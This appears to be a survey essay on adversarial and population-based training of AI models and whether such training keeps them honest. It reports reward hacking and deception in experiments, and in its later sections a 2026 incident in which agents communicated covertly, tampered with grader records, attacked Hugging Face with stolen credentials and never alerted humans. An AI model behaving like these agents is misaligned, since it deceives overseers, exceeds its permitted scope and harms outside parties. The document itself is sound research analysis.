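Debate fails when nobody can find the mistake in a false argument. Alice might turn an easy question into 100 difficult steps, one of them false. Bob may know that her conclusion is wrong but can only guess which step is false, with a 1% chance of being right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes this problem of "obfuscated" arguments. The judge can't side with Bob just because he says there is an error somewhere, since he could say the same about a sound argument.

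*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) still has Alice divide the question into smaller claims, but Bob only has to give each one a probability. He can call each of the 100 steps 99% likely without knowing which is false. Alice then has to choose an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If she can't find the error either, she has no good estimate to challenge.

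Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models with this protocol on long reasoning tasks. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises the more general objection that a debate able to certify a correct answer may still be unable to teach a model to produce one.

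### Early training experiments

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to debate copies of itself about short stories. Each side defended an assigned answer, and the judge could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a model to persuade the same judge without an opponent did not improve accuracy. The trained debaters also quoted 96% more of the story.

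Most of the benefit of debate came from seeing the evidence for both answers side by side, and rebuttal seems to have contributed little. The judge was right in 77% of debates, and in 75% of cases where it read arguments for both answers from advocates who had never seen each other's. It did just as well with one-round debates, which leave no room for a reply.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used school mathematics problems with known answers. They told one model, the prover, to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", and a smaller model, the verifier, scored how convincing each solution was. If v is the amount by which a solution's score exceeded the average for its batch, the reward was:

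| Role | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +v | −v |
| Sneaky | −v | +v |

Any solution that scored below average got −1. The sign of the reward therefore makes a convincing correct solution good for the helpful prover and bad for the sneaky one. The experimenters then trained the next verifier on solutions from both roles, labelled right or wrong, so each successful deception helped the verifier recognise similar ones.

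Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. People working under a time limit became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's, although the second finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct. The method also needs the right answers to set the sign of the reward and to train the verifier, so it can't be used as it stands on questions nobody can answer.

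### Debate without an answer key

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition mathematics without using the correct answers. The same model wrote a solution as Alice and criticised it as Bob, unlike in a league, where different models compete. A weaker judge, which did not change during training, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was r, the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was 1 − r.

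When Alice trained without a critic, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, she had learned to insert remarks impersonating the judge or Bob into almost every solution. With Bob, these tricks were absent late in training, and the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with Bob, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

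Slower learning may explain part of the delay in cheating, because the debate runs used a quarter of the usual learning rate and only about half of each batch trained Alice. It less obviously explains the higher peak. But the peak is only two percentage points higher, and the statistical test overstates the certainty of that gain because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

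Bob's reward is flawed because he earns as much for getting a correct answer rejected as a wrong one. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but late in training he rarely did. In early runs without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing long arguments, which persuaded the judge. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but also left him less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them with limits like these.

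### Auditors that invent findings

AI developers increasingly use language models as auditors, which question a new model before release to look for harmful behaviour. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026), an article on Anthropic's research blog, describes training Claude Haiku 4.5 for this job. Rosu and Wang first scored each investigation on its own, using two rewards. One measured how concerning the findings were. The other gave all-or-nothing scores on target models whose instructions contained a hidden behaviour. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established.

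Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target model in the same scenario and reward the better one. This method was more robust. A likely reason is that an unsupported accusation stands out beside a careful investigation of the same model.

Rosu and Wang also found that they had to include training targets with nothing planted in them to keep false alarms rare. If every target has something planted, no accusation is a false alarm, so the auditor can accuse every target without penalty. In their best set-up, half of each batch trained the auditor to avoid false alarms. That auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model. It scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. Its score for the realism of its investigations, which the training did not separately reward, rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above the larger model's 13.1.

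Kenton and colleagues got the opposite result when they tried pairwise rewards in mathematics. With no critic, the judge saw two solutions and chose the one it judged better, and the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when it scored solutions singly. The judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness, so comparing them mainly trained the model to satisfy those preferences more efficiently. The experiment was preliminary, but it shows that comparing two outputs doesn't always make a grader harder to fool. The results may differ because the experimenters in the auditing experiment had planted the behaviour and knew what there was to find.

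### Competing for customers, votes and attention

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies contests judged by an audience. Two eight-billion-parameter models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Twenty simulated people each read two messages about the same subject and chose one, and training reinforced the message most of them preferred. A separate language model then compared new messages with the source material and flagged false claims.

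These results are from the version of training in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments:

| Task and model | Messages with false claims, before | Messages with false claims, after | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.27% | 50.5% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% | 55.9% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 7.23% | 53.0% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 54.9% |
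| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% | 57.5% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% | 52.4% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them over the original model's 56% of the time.

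Winning and lying are less closely linked than the paper's summary suggests. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won only slightly more often, and Llama's social media posts won more often while becoming more accurate. The summary also pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, but these figures come from two different training methods. Its election figures come from two different models.

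The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't check a claim against the product description. The competing pitch was for the same product, and its writer wrote it without seeing the first. That writer could win by being more appealing, but couldn't point out a falsehood in the other pitch.

### Lying to convict the right player

In hidden-role games, most players try to identify an enemy among them. For *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) built a text version of the game *Among Us*, in which four crewmates complete tasks while one imposter tries to kill them. When a crewmate finds a body, the survivors discuss what they saw and vote to eject someone.

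The experimenters trained listening and speaking separately. For listening, each crewmate learned to predict the imposter's identity from its observations and the discussion. For speaking, they asked every surviving crewmate before and after each message who the imposter was. If B is the sum of the probabilities that the crewmates give to the right player, the speaker's reward was

B after the message − B before it

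and the imposter's had the opposite sign. Suppose that all four crewmates start at 25%, so B is 1.0, and an accusation against the real imposter raises each of them to 45%, so B is 1.8. The accuser earns 0.8. If the imposter's denial brings everyone back to 25%, the imposter earns 0.8.

Crewmates trained in both listening and speaking won twice as often as crewmates trained only on the results of the game, though listening contributed more than speaking. But the crewmates often made up evidence against the real imposter. The reward depended only on whether the others' beliefs about who the imposter was became more accurate, so it reinforced invented sightings even though they misled the others about what the speaker had seen.

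The imposter stood to gain by exposing such a lie but could not prove it. Each player saw only the room it was in, and an innocent player's denial sounds much like a guilty one's. Imposters learned instead to accuse others in the crewmates' style, and crewmates who had witnessed nothing tended to support whatever accusations they heard.

Opposed interests could also end discussion. When all the crewmates learned at the same time, they sometimes learned to say nothing and eject whoever spoke, which worked until the imposter learned to stay quiet too. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by keeping one crewmate's behaviour fixed.

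Earlier, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, gave some agents a bonus for misleading others about their role, and those agents also performed better. Agents that know their role only from a prompt seem to lie less. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of *Among Us* between language models that had not been trained for the game. The models deceived mostly through vague or hedged statements and told few outright lies, and their deception had no reliable effect on who won.

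### When an opponent helps

Much of the difference between these results comes from whether the judge can check a claim and whether a rival gains by exposing a false one.

| Contest | Can the judge check? | Does a rival gain by exposing a falsehood? | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate in mathematics | Partly | Yes | Judge stayed accurate for longer |
| Paired solutions in mathematics | Partly | No | Model exploited the judge faster |
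| Paired audits | Partly, with a planted behaviour to find | No | Fewer invented findings |
| Messages to an audience | No | No | More false claims in five of six cases |
| Hidden-role game | Rarely | Yes | Invented evidence |

The experiments differ in many other ways, so the table can't show how much each condition matters. But the hidden-role game suggests that a rival's incentive to expose lies is of little use when the judge can't tell true accusations from false ones.

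A judge that can check answers may stop doing so once it hears a critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger ones on programming problems and logic puzzles, without training any of them. The critic was free to agree with the proposed answer. Compared with hearing only the proposer's defence, debate made the judge substantially more accurate in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. In those pairings, the judge also checked answers far less often after hearing the critic, and summarised the criticism instead of testing it. These differences may explain why debate didn't help, but five pairings are too few to confirm it.

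Kenton and colleagues minimized the judge's checking by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob, the critic, then relied mostly on bluffs, such as invented quotations from Alice's solution, and easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply made the judge more accurate and improved her solutions, though she also learned to use capital letters and accuse Bob. But in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, rebuttals made no measurable difference. Replies may matter more in training, where critics have time to learn which bluffs succeed.

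El and Zou's sales task would be a good way to test the two conditions separately. Experimenters could let customers read the product description, reward the rival seller for pointing out false claims, do both, or do neither. If the argument for debate is right, rewarding the rival should reduce false claims much more when customers can read the description.

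## Selecting whole models from a population

In a debate, both sides are usually copies of one model, which keeps training whichever side wins. Population methods instead replace the losing models with copies of the winners, so selection acts on a whole network and all its behaviors together.

### How population-based training works

Reinforcement learning depends on settings that the gradient doesn't adjust, such as the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the weights. Developers usually try many combinations and keep the best run. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, adjusted the settings during a single run instead. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, one version of the procedure went as follows:

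1. Start between 10 and 80 models with different settings and train them in parallel.
2. After a few million steps of play, rank each model by its recent average reward.
3. If a model is in the bottom fifth, overwrite its weights and settings with those of a model drawn at random from the top fifth.
4. Multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, then resume training.

At the end, the procedure returns the model with the highest score. With 40 models on a set of 3D game levels, the best model averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% when trying random settings on the same number of models. Copying only the weights or only the settings helped less.

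The score used to choose which models to copy can differ from the one used in gradient training. In a translation experiment, gradient training improved the models' word-by-word predictions, while copying depended on how closely whole translations matched human ones. Similarly, a developer could train on task reward and copy models according to a test of honesty, though Jaderberg and colleagues measured only performance.

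### Habits that travel with the score

Suppose that 4 of 20 models have a habit of claiming to have checked sources, and that the habit doesn't affect their scores. After enough rounds of copying, the whole population will descend from one of the original 20. There is a one-in-five chance that this ancestor had the habit, in which case every model will have it unless further training removes it. Averaged over many populations, the habit stays equally common, as the Price equation implies for a trait that doesn't covary with reward. But a developer normally runs only one population, in which either all the models end up with the habit or none do.

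Copying can also spread a habit that lowers the score, because it compares only the models' total scores. If inventing sources lowers a model's score by 2 points, but the model is 10 points ahead of the other models because it is better at arithmetic, copying spreads both the skill at arithmetic and the habit of inventing sources. The gradient training between rounds can still separate the two, because it compares answers from the same model, some with invented sources and some without.

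### Rewards that evolve

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) trained a population of 30 agents to play capture the flag in a 3D video game, in teams drawn from that population. A match involves thousands of actions and ends in a single win or loss, which is too little information to learn from. Each agent therefore had its own internal reward, a set of weights on 13 game events such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent. In the short term, gradient training taught each agent to earn this reward. Over a longer period, population-based training copied the agents that won more matches and altered the copies' internal rewards.

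The internal rewards changed as the agents improved. Picking up the opponents' flag carried a lot of weight early on and less later, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for letting them capture a flag both doubled. A pair of trained agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of human players.

The agents had no way to send messages outside the game. The experimenters measured how well the agents played and analysed their tactics, their use of memory and how their internal activity represented the state of the game, but none of this tested honesty. If such agents could report to one another, an internal reward for accurate reports would survive only if it helped them win.

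### A league with exploiters

A model that only plays against itself can cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, learning to beat its latest strategy while forgetting how to beat an older one. To avoid this, DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its system for the strategy game StarCraft II, in a league. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained three main agents alongside nine with a special role, called "exploiters", and regularly added frozen copies of all of them to the league as further opponents.

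DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post announcing the results, describes the exploiters as helping the main agents by exposing their flaws. But the exploiters got the same basic reward as every other agent, which was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. They differed mainly in whom they played. Three of the exploiters faced only the main agents, past or present, so they could earn reward with a trick that worked only on those agents. Once such an exploiter was beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or had run out of time, the program saved a copy and reset the original to look for another weakness.

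The main agents then played their hardest opponents more often. The program chose each opponent with probability proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and p is a positive constant. If p is 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time appears 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. Without this weighting, an agent that always loses to one opponent out of 100 and always beats the rest still wins 99% of its games, so it gains little by learning to beat that one.

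In a smaller test, adding the exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. The full system ranked above 99.8% of active human players. These results concern skill at a game whose rules determine the winner. But averages are a weak test of honesty too, because a model that misreports in only one kind of situation loses very little on an average score. A league could train exploiters to find that situation if their grader could recognise a false report.

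### A reward network shared by the group

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) used a population to address free-riding. They drew groups of five agents from a population of 50 to play two games, Cleanup and Harvest. Cleanup resembles the apple-and-river game described earlier, in which cleaning earned nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so a group that picks them all at once has none later. Agents could also give up 1 point to make another player lose 50.

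Each agent learned from its own points plus an internal reward. A very small neural network, the reward network, calculated this internal reward from the points that all five players had recently earned, so an agent could come to value other players' success or dislike inequality. The weights of the reward networks evolved while the agents' policies learned by gradient training. Wang and colleagues varied how they formed the groups and who shared a reward network:

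| Grouping | Reward network | Group's total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| Random | One per agent | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Cooperators with cooperators | None | Same as random grouping without a network |
| Cooperators with cooperators | One per agent | Very high |
| Random | One shared by the group | About as high as with sorted groups and one network per agent |

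With random groups and separate networks, evolution favoured selfish reward networks, because each network spread according to its own agent's points. Grouping cooperators together removed that advantage, much as the sorted groups in the four-agent example did. But this grouping required a reliable measure of cooperation, which the experimenters calculated themselves. In Cleanup they used the time an agent had spent cleaning. In Harvest they used how far an agent's score fell below the group's average, so an agent that was bad at finding apples would have counted as cooperative.

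The shared network needed no such measure. In each episode, all five players used the same reward network, and its chance of being copied depended on the group's total. This is a form of group selection. Because each group had only one reward network, a selfish network couldn't gain by exploiting a generous one in the same group, and networks competed only through their groups' totals. The policies still competed individually. If two agents cleaned and earned 50 each while three picked apples and earned 150 each, the program credited the reward network with 550 but ranked the cleaners' policies below the others. Wang and colleagues note that this differs from the standard model of group selection, in which individuals belong to a group, because each policy received a different reward network in each episode.

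The evolved networks also differed between games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other players' success rewarding. In Harvest, the networks evolved a more complex rule, perhaps because agents also had to discourage others from picking too much. When the networks used players' expected future points instead of their recent ones, groups generally did worse and learning was less stable.

Wang and colleagues measured cooperation but not honesty. Their agents had little opportunity to deceive, since every reward network received the other players' true scores. The researchers suggest adding noise or deception in later work. If agents had to report their own scores, a false report could change what the others found rewarding, and selection on the group's total score would discourage the false report only if it lowered that total.

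### Scoring whole settings of a language model

Language models are expensive to train, so large populations of them are rare. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, found a cheaper way to score whole models. Their method adds random noise to all the weights of one model to make 30 slightly different versions, and gives each version a single score for its answers. It then moves the original towards the noise that did well:

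θ_new = θ + α · (1/N) · Σₙ Zₙ εₙ

Here θ is the full set of weights, εₙ is the noise added to version n, and Zₙ is that version's score, standardised as in GRPO. N is the number of versions and α is the step size. This method assigns credit to a change in the entire network, rather than to the tokens of an answer as GRPO does.

On a number puzzle, the evolution strategy raised a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.0% to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% for the best GRPO run. Qiu and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter model to give short answers, with a reward that depended only on length. The model trained with GRPO sometimes learned to write a few nonsense symbols, unless a strong enough penalty kept it close to its starting point. The evolution strategy achieved similar rewards without that penalty, and the model didn't produce nonsense.

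They suggest this is because the method rewards a neighbourhood of similar models. If a hack works only at one precise setting of the weights, most of the noisy versions will fail at it and lower the average reward. They haven't tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the method would offer little protection against habits that survive small changes to the weights, and agreeing with users may well be one of them.

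The experiment also didn't measure honesty. One prompt asked for a primary colour, with "Red" as the reference answer. "Tan" is the same length, so it would earn full marks despite being wrong. Evolutionary search can also find hacks. In AlphaEvolve, language models repeatedly rewrite programs, and the system uses an automatic score to choose which to keep. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians using AlphaEvolve, describes reward hacking as frequent, even though a separate prompt checked for common loopholes before each search. One user said that often when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating."

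### Evolving the instructions

In other experiments, all the agents use the same language model, and selection acts on the text that instructs them. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a game in which one agent gives away some of its resources and the recipient gets double that amount. After 12 rounds, the richest half survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors'. Over ten generations, average wealth rose among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not reliably among those running Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. Even with Claude, two of the five runs failed. Average donations started at 44% and 47% in those two runs and at 50% or more in the three successful ones.

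Donors saw an accurate record of what the recipient and its earlier partners had given, so no agent could lie about its past. Vallinder and Hughes suggest letting recipients write reviews of donors, which would make the game a test of honesty. Several later studies also looked only at cooperation. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of newer models and prompts. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated users who copy more successful users' assistants, and *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) let agents propose and vote on shared rules.

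*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of a trait that spreads without earning anything. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, received 100 units for every answer to an arithmetic problem. One market fined them 500 units for a wrong answer. The other charged them 1 unit per token and did not fine mistakes. When an agent went bankrupt, a rewritten copy of a successful agent's instructions replaced it. In a third condition, the program removed and copied agents at random.

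| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random copying | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the second market, agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and went bankrupt, and instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" took over, even though nothing in the market rewarded wrong answers. In eight of the ten runs, the final population descended from a single founder.

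Accuracy also seems to have risen in the random condition, where there was no selection, probably because the model that rewrote the instructions tended to make them more thorough. That rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that selection explains only part of the increase from 37% to 94%. Vallinder and Hughes had no random condition for comparison, so some of their result could have arisen because Claude tended to write more generous strategies.

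An agent that submits a number without working it out is guessing without warning the customer. Pilgrim and colleagues measured accuracy, but they didn't check whether the agents knew their answers were unreliable.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured deception among agents competing for contracts. The agents described their abilities to a client that couldn't check them, while an auditor with access to the facts counted false claims. After one session, each agent reviewed the session and rewrote its own instructions. Although the agents were never told to deceive, the share of turns containing a falsehood then rose by 12 to 20 percentage points in all six models tested. For GPT-5, that share rose from 64% to 78%, and the share of contracts won rose from 6% to 48%.

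This was a single revision by each agent, with no population and no copying of winners, so it isn't evidence about selection. It also doesn't show that the extra falsehoods won the contracts, because the agents changed other things in the same revision. When Ying and colleagues told agents to prioritise honesty, false statements appeared in only about 40% of turns, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract. But it made more than five false claims per session, compared with under four after unguided revision. They interpret this as more intense rhetoric, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims, which would mean there were more false claims in fewer turns.

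### Choosing which version to release

Even a developer who trains only one model usually selects from a population. Training programs save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals, and the developer releases the one with the best test results. If the test counts only correct answers, a developer could penalise wrong guesses throughout training and still release the checkpoint that guesses most. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, checkpoint A answers 60 correctly and admits that it doesn't know the other 40, while checkpoint B answers 64 correctly and gets 36 wrong. B scores higher on a test that counts only correct answers, but if the test subtracts a point for each error, A wins by 60 to 28.

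Luck also affects the choice. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each test score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. Jaderberg and colleagues faced a related problem when they trained image generators. Selecting on the score they reported could have favoured generators that merely suited that measure, so they used one automatic score to choose the best generator and another to report its quality.

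Honesty tests need the same separation. If a developer picks the checkpoint with the fewest detected lies, that checkpoint may be the most honest one or the one whose lies the test is worst at detecting. To tell the difference, the developer needs a second test that detects lies in another way and wasn't used to pick the checkpoint.

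## Disputed point: does a team's honesty extend to those outside it?

Even when all the members of a team share its reward, the team's grader, its user and the public do not. Optimists can hope that honesty between teammates will extend to these outsiders, because the same weights produce both the messages to teammates and the reports to outsiders. Pessimists can reply that a model can easily distinguish a teammate from a grader, and that a team whose members inform one another well may also be better at deceiving everyone else.

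A direct test would train teams on a shared reward, then compare how accurately the members informed one another and outsiders. Park's student experiment measured only how much teams misled their monitor, and found no difference between shared reward and individual grades. The other evidence comes from an incident at OpenAI, which has disclosed little about how it trained the agents involved, and from experiments on models that the experimenters did not train as teams.

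### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Some of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared internal service. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research wrote it. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of those agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

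Most of the agents on the message board were stuck. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a published description of the test, and they believed an automated grader would check the record of each agent's actions and reject answers obtained by cheating. They looked for ways to deceive this grader, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so these efforts did not improve their scores.

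The agents were mostly open with one another. They shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and METR noticed no free-riding. Agents that set off false alarms apologised and corrected the record. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had sent them. In at least one case, however, an agent considered keeping a method from the others until it had finished using it.

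METR did not measure how accurate the messages were, and some were wrong. The agents' belief about the grader was false, and so were several confident predictions about when their computers would restart. These seem to have been errors rather than deception, but they still misled other agents.

The agents treated the grader very differently. At least 20% of those in METR's sample showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% did so, in what looked like small trials. Tampering spread partly through the board. One agent announced a working technique there on the afternoon of 9 July, and at least 30 agents had altered their records by the end of the day. They discussed these plans openly in their chains of thought and named the automated grader as the target. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to deceive people, such as harmless-sounding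 descriptions of malicious code that they sent to Hugging Face.

So agents can be candid with one another while they try to deceive a grader. But single agents also try to fool graders, so the incident doesn't show that working together gave these agents the motive to deceive. Working together did make them more capable. METR judged that the group achieved several things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone.

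### Agents that gave up their own scores

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. For example, an agent could set up a program to report on the grader's behaviour after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. The agent would never see the report, and a fault in the program could spoil the agent's own result. One agent that did this described it as altruistic. Others volunteered for experiments that, if unsuccessful, would almost certainly stop them from completing their own tasks.

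One coordinating agent assigned others to recruit volunteers. The recruiters looked for agents with little working time left and argued that agents that had already seen the answer had nothing to lose, because the grader would fail them anyway. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that the information would "save hundreds" and asked it to keep its promise, and the reluctant agent seems to have agreed. Another agent still had a lot of time left but reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

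The agent that had first proposed the reporting programs, by contrast, deleted its own program minutes before submitting its answer. It had estimated that the program had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its result.

Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time quickly joined the attack on Hugging Face, although many recognised that it was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR describes one agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, and complied when another agent vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access.

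No agent alerted a human. METR's search found only three to six that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. One agent found an exposed security key and asked for urgent containment, but it posted the request to the message board.

### What the records establish

The messages and transcripts establish that agents shared information, asked one another to make sacrifices, and altered records. Their motives are less certain. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts to study in six days, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to read most of them. That model labelled the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

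| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

METR did not check these labels in detail, and its search for altered records missed several known cases, including one by the agent that founded the board. METR's statement that it noticed no free-riding is therefore weaker evidence than a careful count would be.

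METR's remit did not cover how training produced the behaviour, so that part of the account comes from OpenAI. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that it trains models to work together through an official collaboration tool. When it reviewed past training, it found rare cases in which agents without the tool had improvised ways to communicate, and training had then reinforced this. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit began as a generalisation from training with the tool, though it reports no experiment testing this. In their accounts, neither OpenAI nor METR states how training divided the reward among cooperating agents.

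### Shared reward, obedience or reward hacking?

Shared reward could explain the sacrifices if agents learned to help one another in training and carried the habit into a test that scored each one separately. Suppose five agents each receive the sum of all five scores. One has a 10% chance of solving its task and can give up that chance to raise each of the others' chances by 5 percentage points. Its own expected score falls by 0.1, but the other four gain 0.2 in total, so shared reward reinforces the sacrifice and individual reward discourages it. This explanation fits the agents that volunteered before anyone recruited them, and the agent that weighed its program's value to the others against its own risk.

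But training can teach an agent to give up its score only if the agent has one. OpenAI describes a collaboration tool that lets a model delegate parts of a task to a few sub-agents, and a sub-agent that only reports back may have no score of its own.

Training with delegation could instead have taught agents to obey. If sub-agents earn reward when the lead agent succeeds, as in Xu and colleagues' *WideSeek-R1*, they can earn it by doing what other agents ask, without working out whether a request helps anyone. An agent trained this way would give up its score because a recruiter told it to. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that came, directly or through others, from a single coordinator. OpenAI also reports that agents did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. In one case, an agent hesitated because it lacked permission to run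 code on Hugging Face's systems, and another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. However, some agents volunteered without being asked, which obedience doesn't explain.

Ordinary reward hacking requires no team training. An agent with an impossible task would gain from any general way of fooling the grader, so it could benefit from helping to find one. This explains why unsolved tasks dominated the board, and why nearly all the agents that joined the attack sought information about the grader. It also makes the sacrifices look less generous, because many of the volunteers expected to fail anyway. But having nothing to lose doesn't give an agent a reason to help, and it can't benefit from a report that arrives after it has stopped running.

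Reward hacking therefore probably explains what the agents were looking for, but not everything they did for one another. Either shared reward or obedience could explain the rest, and both may have contributed. Being copies of one model would not be enough to explain it, because Hamilton's rule for clones doesn't apply to gradient training.

Experimenters could separate the explanations by varying the benefit to other agents and the pressure from them independently. In the first two situations below, the agent still has a good chance of passing its own task:

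| Situation | If shared reward is the cause | If obedience is the cause | If reward hacking is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up its score would help others a lot, but nobody asks | Gives it up | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Giving up its score would help nobody, but another agent insists | Keeps it | Gives it up | Keeps it |
| Its own task is finished and others need help | Helps | Helps if asked | Has no reason to help |

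None of these explanations gives an agent a reason to be honest with the grader. Under shared reward, deceiving the grader can raise every agent's score. An obedient agent will deceive the grader when another agent asks, and a reward hacker will do so to raise its own score.

Any disposition the models had depended heavily on their instructions. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that the agents' tendency to compromise computer systems during this evaluation could fall by more than 99% when they ran with the instructions and software of its coding product.

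### Claude agents as allies and rivals

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), published two weeks before the reports on the incident, describes Claude agents in several kinds of group. In one experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They had a shared forum and instructions to review one another's findings, and they built tools and learned to specialise. Agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws this way, while agents working independently found 21. But the group processed about four times as much text and searched more of the code. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the areas that the independent agents had searched, the two methods found about as many flaws relative to the amount of text they processed.

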